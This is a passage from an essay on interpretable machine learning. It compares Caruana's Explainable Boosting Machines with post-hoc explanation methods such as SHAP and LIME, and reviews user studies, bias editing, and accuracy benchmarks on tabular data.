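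Selbæk and Hammer then used AUC to measure how well each model predicted the true outcomes. The black boxes averaged 91.7, a GAM trained directly on the data 90.0, the SHAP-based predictor 89.5 and the LIME-based one 84.5. A plain linear model got 88.3. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations works well, because users keep its extra accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown them. They say their results are some evidence against Rudin's position but don't settle the debate.

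That conclusion seems too generous to me. The SHAP curves contain nearly as much information about the outcome as the GAM does, but the user's predictions come from the black box, and the curves miss about a fifth of the variation in those predictions. Someone who uses the GAM can see everything that goes into its predictions. The black box's 1.7-point advantage is real and would be worth having for some purposes, but it probably comes largely from interactions that the curves don't show. The GAM in this comparison also had no pairwise terms, unlike many EBMs.

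The factual findings of the two 2026 papers are compatible. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measure whether an explainer ranks features correctly, while Selbæk and Hammer measure how well its curves reproduce predictions. Ranking two features of nearly equal importance in the wrong order lowers τ but hardly changes any prediction. SHAP also scores well above LIME in both papers.

They disagree about what to do. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that any decision with stakes high enough to require explanations also requires a model whose explanations are exact. One reason is that their EBM was about as accurate as the black boxes, so a black box offered no benefit to offset its approximate explanations.

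### Reading LIME's output as rules

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) looked for a way to explain credit decisions honestly without revealing a company's whole model. Their model was a set of rules, such as "deny the loan if income is below $5,000". They used LIME as one of several comparisons. LIME can present its output as conditions on the features, so they treated those conditions as rules and applied them to new applicants.

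The false-positive rate is the share of applicants the rules flag among those the model does not. It was 19.78% on the FICO data, 15.71% on a German credit dataset and 3.33% on a smaller loan dataset. The other explanations all scored 0, which was guaranteed because each included every condition of a rule the model had used.

The test treats LIME's conditions as sufficient for a denial, though LIME presents them only as weighted influences near one case. Zhong and colleagues say they had to "coerce" LIME into the comparison. But a rejected applicant might easily read "income below $5,000 and age under 20" as the reason for the decision, and on the FICO data that kind of reading would often be wrong. Zhong and colleagues left SHAP out because it reports how important the features are but not how the model combines them.

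### How data scientists use SHAP and GAMs

Even an exact explanation is of little use if people misread it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, including Caruana, studied this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in a census dataset used to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, which imitates a common way of filling in missing values and made the predictions spike at that age.

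Eleven data scientists then explored the data and a trained model. Six had a GAM from InterpretML, and five had SHAP plots for a boosted decision tree model. The models were about equally accurate. On average, the participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 noticed the age problem, and one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under several names. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

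One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Caruana argues that users of glass-box models don't need to know what to look for in advance, but his argument depends on users questioning what they see, which this GAM user didn't do.

Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists. Each saw either GAM or SHAP plots, and about half saw versions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. GAM users answered more factual questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users did, felt more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the feature names had been rearranged.

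These results favour GAMs, but the two groups saw different models and different plot designs, so better graphics might explain some of the gap. Several of the researchers also helped develop InterpretML.

Both groups trusted the tools too much. About two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, and those who saw the scrambled plots were no less willing to deploy it. At most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on any type of plot meant, and about half didn't understand it at all. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less keen to deploy the model.

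### Curves compared with decision trees

Tan and colleagues ran a smaller study with 50 people who had some training in machine learning. They distilled the bike-rental neural net into several forms and showed each person only one. No participant saw SHAP or LIME, so the study compares ways of presenting a distilled model and does not test Caruana's preference for glass-box models over those two methods.

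In the main comparison, 24 people saw either additive curves for five features or a decision tree that used the same features and was about as accurate. Of those who saw the curves, 45% ranked all five features correctly by importance and 75% described the two daily rush hours. Nobody who saw the tree did either.

The data also contained an error that made bike demand look lower in spring than in winter. Of the people who read the curves, 33% caught it, compared with 8% of those who read the tree. With about a dozen people in each group, that difference is roughly three people and could easily be chance. The difference in ranking all five features is less likely to be chance, though it also amounts to about five people.

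Curves were worse for reading off exact numbers. In another part of the study, 14 people saw versions with only two features. Everyone with the small tree could work out how the prediction changed when the temperature rose, but only 14% of those with curves could. But the small tree was less accurate, with an error of 1.30 compared with 1.14 for the two curves.

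## Caruana's alternative, and when he accepts post-hoc methods

The model that Caruana recommends in place of a black box is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It has the form of a GAM plus a limited number of pairwise terms:

score = b + Σ f(i) + Σ f(i, j)

Here b is a constant, f(i) is the curve for feature i, and f(i, j) is a term for a pair of features that a reader can view as a heat map. The first sum covers every feature, and the second covers only a few selected pairs. If the outcome is a number, such as bike rentals, the score is the prediction. If the outcome is yes or no, the score is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability.

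Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani invented GAMs in the 1980s. Caruana told Microsoft Research that statisticians had kept the curves too smooth and simple, and that his group gained accuracy by allowing more complex curves.

### How an EBM learns its curves

Boosting builds a model from many small corrections. The slides for *Explanation & Interpretability* outline how an EBM does this:

1. Start with a flat curve for every feature.
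2. Take the first feature, fit a small decision tree that uses only this feature to the model's current errors, and add a fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve.
3. Do the same for the next feature, using the errors that are left, and continue through all the features.
4. Repeat the whole round many times, until predictions on held-out cases stop improving.
5. Freeze the curves and calculate the errors that remain.
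6. Rank all possible pairs of features with FAST, a quick method for estimating how much of the remaining error each pair could explain. The user decides how many pairs to keep.
7. Fit terms for those pairs to the remaining errors, again in rotation.

The earlier model F = 4 × x1 × x2 shows why the order matters. The first four steps produce the best additive summary, which is too low by 1 when the features match and too high by 1 when they differ. The curves are frozen before the pairwise term is fitted, so that term learns exactly these errors, and the EBM ends up with the longer of the two formulas for F.

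Ordinary boosting picks whichever feature reduces the error most at each step, so a strong feature can absorb the effects of weaker ones that correlate with it. EBMs instead train on each feature in turn. They also repeat the training on different subsamples of the data and average the resulting curves, which makes the curves more stable, as Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) explain in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*.

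### Reading and editing the model

An EBM can contain millions of trees and still be readable, because each tree in the first stage uses only one feature. All the trees for age, for example, add up to a single curve, which the computer stores as a table. To make a prediction, it looks up one value for each feature and each selected pair, then adds them. A person could do the same sum by hand from the graphs.

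This is why Caruana calls the explanation exact. *Neural Additive Models* (2021), which he wrote with Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, describes a GAM that uses small neural nets instead of trees. The paper calls the model's graphs "an exact description" of how it computes a prediction, and the same is true of an EBM's graphs.

A SHAP explanation covers one case, whereas an EBM's age curve applies to every patient and shows the contribution at every age. Only the pairwise terms can make the effect of age differ between patients, and the reader can see those too.

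Since the curves are the model, changing a curve changes the predictions. Suppose an EBM gives patients with asthma a score 0.5 lower than otherwise identical patients without it, and predicts a 12% risk of death for one asthmatic. If a doctor removes this difference by raising the score for asthma, the patient's predicted odds of death rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the predicted risk becomes 18%. Predictions for patients without asthma stay the same. If asthma also appears in pairwise terms, the doctor has to edit those as well.

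Users can also correct the shape of a whole curve. In his 2022 slides, Caruana repairs the pneumonia model's risk curve above age 100 by requiring that risk never fall with age. A standard method averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order, so that risks of 2, 5 and 3 become 2, 4 and 4. *GAM Changer* (2021) is a tool that lets people edit curves interactively. Caruana notes that the unedited pneumonia model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care and won't change anyone's treatment.

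He advises developers to train the model with features that might cause trouble, then edit or delete terms after seeing what it learned. The instruction in the slides is "Let model become as biased as it can be". If the developer removes race beforehand, the model may learn the same pattern through postcodes, where it is harder to spot.

Editing can require more than deleting a term. In the cardiovascular study that also tested LIME and KernelSHAP, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that their EBM detected 75.4% of past heart attacks among women and 89.0% among men. Over five runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Setting every term that involved sex to zero still left a gap of 4.3 points, which they attribute to other features that carry information about sex. When they also adjusted the model's constant separately for men and women, the gap shrank to 1.0 points. Separate decision thresholds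 for men and women worked about as well, including for the black-box XGBoost model. Editing did not produce a fairer result than separate thresholds in this case, but it let anyone inspect the change.

### What this adds in the asthma case

SHAP would probably have caught the asthma pattern too. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) tested how closely a SHAP summary follows a neural net. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, an earlier version of their paper on additive explanations, they trained a new net on the pneumonia data and measured how far several sets of curves were from its log-odds. The typical error was 0.46 for curves made by averaging SHAP values and 0.35 for distilled curves.

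For comparison, halving a small risk lowers the log-odds by about 0.7, and asthmatics in the data died almost half as often as other patients. So for a typical patient, the SHAP-based curves were wrong by almost as much as the asthma effect. But that error comes from all 46 features together, and an effect shared by many asthmatics would most likely still be visible. A pattern that affects few patients, or that depends on two features at once, could more easily disappear.

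A doctor who checks every curve and pairwise term in an EBM can see any such pattern. Fixes are also easier to confirm, because an edit to an EBM is directly visible. If Caruana had retrained the neural net to remove the asthma pattern, he would have had to check the result with an approximate method.

Neither kind of model reveals why asthmatics died less often, and test data from patients who received the same care can't confirm that an edit was right. The safety of an edited EBM therefore depends on the judgement of whoever edits it.

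### Whether glass-box models are less accurate

Caruana's recommendation would be much harder to accept if readable models predicted badly. He has claimed, with varying strength, that they predict well. In 2018 he said the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility was gone "for certain kinds of problems". His 2020 slides call the trade-off "Often Not True!", and the 2022 slides drop the "often" for tabular data. The abstract of his 2024 talk at the NeurIPS conference, *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data*, says the belief that glass-box models must be less accurate "does not appear to be true for tabular data".

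Both sets of slides cite *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020), which Caruana co-wrote. In its tests on ten datasets with yes/no outcomes, EBMs without pairwise terms had an average AUC of 86.6, the same as XGBoost and better than a random forest's 85.5. EBMs did worse on some datasets, including one set of intensive-care records where the random forest scored 86.0 and the EBM 83.4. The slides also cite the work on neural additive models, in which an ordinary neural net predicted California house prices with an error of 0.492, about 12% lower than the EBM's 0.557.

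The strongest evidence against the claim comes from larger comparisons by other groups. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and rated models by Elo, the system used for chess players. If one model's rating is d points below another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

After tuning, the EBM was rated 1,292, XGBoost 1,446 and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, 1,532. These ratings imply that the EBM would beat XGBoost on about 29% of datasets and LightGBM on about 20%. The comparison did not handicap the EBM, since its own developers supplied the range of settings to try. (The ratings also rely on a technique for combining several versions of a model that Caruana helped invent in 2004.)

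Boosted trees have since fallen well behind tabular foundation models, which are neural nets trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, these models read its labelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one such model, reproduces the TabArena leaderboard as of October 2026. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, had an Elo rating of 1,957 and LightGBM had 1,411, which implies that Kumo-Tabular would beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. No EBM was among the top 39 of the 99 entries.

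Elo counts wins but not their size, so a model could lose nearly every comparison by a trivial margin. But the leaderboard also reports how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset. That gap averaged 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular, which is more than a trivial difference.

The cardiovascular study found almost no difference between the models. After two features that gave away the diagnosis were removed, the AUC was 84.30 for both the EBM and XGBoost, 84.39 for CatBoost (a third boosted-tree method) and 84.40 for TabICL, a foundation model. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that transparency "cost nothing measurable". But logistic regression reached 84.05, so complex models had little room to do better on this survey, and TabICL is older than the current leading models.

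These results are compatible if datasets differ in how much a complex model can extract from them. A health survey leaves out much of what causes heart attacks, so every model soon reaches the same limit on accuracy. Rudin makes this argument about noisy data, and it applies to many of the medical and criminal-justice problems Caruana cares about most, but not to all tabular data.

Other GAMs may narrow the gap. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a GAM with smooth curves and pairwise terms on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 models. It also lost less accuracy than LightGBM when they held out a region of cases for testing in each of 40 datasets. But it includes a term for every pair of features, so a reader would have to check 1,035 heat maps for the pneumonia data.

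EBMs are a good choice of interpretable model, but not always the best one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting yes/no outcomes. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using an interpretable model.

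Caruana's 2020 wording holds up much better than his 2022 wording. There is often no trade-off, but on many tabular datasets a black box now predicts noticeably better. In his 2022 slides, he sensibly advises checking by comparing the EBM's accuracy with that of several black boxes on the data at hand. Given the 2026 results, a foundation model belongs in that comparison.

### What exact curves can still get wrong

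Caruana limits his claim to tabular data because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, a GAM is interpretable only if its features are. A doctor can interpret a curve for a patient's age, but not one for the brightness of a single pixel in an X-ray. For images and text, there is no comparable glass-box alternative to post-hoc methods.

Correlated features are a problem even in tabular data. If two features are nearly identical, rotation will split their joint effect roughly equally between them. Both curves describe the model exactly, but a reader might conclude that neither feature matters much, and someone who deletes one curve will leave about half the effect in place.

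Chang and colleagues document a more awkward problem, which is that GAMs with nearly the same accuracy can show different patterns in the same data. They trained several kinds of GAM on COMPAS data about whether defendants reoffended. One with smooth curves showed a strong effect of race and had an AUC of 74.3. A variant of the EBM that always picks the most useful feature, instead of cycling through the features in turn, showed almost no effect of race and had an AUC of 74.5. A reader who trusted the slightly more accurate model would have concluded that the data contained no racial bias.

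They argue that the variant hides such effects in other features, and they recommend the standard EBM partly because rotation makes it use more features. On census data, the variant's prediction loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category.

They also prefer tree-based GAMs because trees can represent sudden jumps. In intensive-care records, the EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332 on a measure of lung function. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The smooth GAM blurred the drop and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. But trees can also produce false jumps. When Chang and colleagues simulated outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based GAMs still showed an abrupt change at 225.

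None of this is a reason to prefer LIME or SHAP, because equally accurate neural nets can also learn different patterns, and a post-hoc method would add its own approximation. An EBM's graphs are exact only as a description of the model, so an EBM that shows no effect of race does not prove that the data are free of racial bias. In his slides, Caruana recommends comparing the graphs with those from models trained on other data, such as records from other years, and having data scientists investigate anomalies with experts in the field.

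### The rule for choosing

The 2020 slides say that people must use black-box explanation methods, among which Caruana lists LIME, SHAP and partial dependence, in four situations:

- They don't have the training data.
- Somebody else trained the model and gave it to them.
- The task requires a specific black box, such as a neural net or boosted trees.
- They want to understand a complex pipeline from beginning to end.

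People who have the data and are training the model themselves should use a glass box, especially if they will also have to debug and improve it.

Most of this is hard to dispute. A regulator who can only query a lender's model can't act on advice to use an EBM, and replacing one model in a pipeline with an EBM doesn't explain the rest. But the third situation is vague, because the slides don't say what counts as a requirement. If a hospital needs the most accurate predictions and a foundation model is clearly more accurate, the exception could apply even to a team that has all its own data. That team would also meet the second condition, since someone else trained the foundation model. The rule was clearer in 2020, when a team with its own data normally trained its own model.

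Although Caruana ranks SHAP and LIME second, he has taught alongside the researchers who led their development. He gave a tutorial on intelligible and explainable machine learning with Scott Lundberg (SHAP) and Marco Tulio Ribeiro (LIME) at the KDD conference in 2020. The InterpretML package also includes both methods.

### Caruana's own post-hoc method

Caruana also helped develop a post-hoc method, based on distillation, for cases in which the black box can't be replaced. In the podcast he traced distillation to a graduate student in the early 1990s who trained a decision tree to mimic a neural net. About a decade later, Caruana's group at Cornell used the same technique to replace slow collections of a thousand models with one small, fast model. He later returned to the original purpose of making a black box understandable.

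When the distilled curves are tree-based, the fitting cycles through the features one at a time, as it does in an EBM. The neural net can keep making the predictions while people study the curves.

The 2018 distillation paper tests whether the curves reveal what a net has learned. Caruana and his colleagues trained a net on pneumonia data in which doctors had grouped blood oxygen and breathing rate into a few ranges. They then fitted curves to the net's outputs using only the original, ungrouped measurements. The curves had steps in the expected places, so distillation had recovered the doctors' ranges from the net's behaviour. They also tracked a net as it trained for too long. They had expected its curves to get bumpier, but the main change was that its predictions became too confident.

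The paper states that its curves "do not aim at competing with local explanations" but complement them by showing a model's overall behaviour. The measurements fit Caruana's remark in 2018 that distillation was not yet perfect. On the loan data, the distilled curves differed from the net's predictions by 1.74, compared with 4.83 for SHAP-based curves. But the net's predictions themselves differed from the truth by only 1.91. On bike rentals, the distilled curves were more than twice as far from the net's predictions as those predictions were from the truth.
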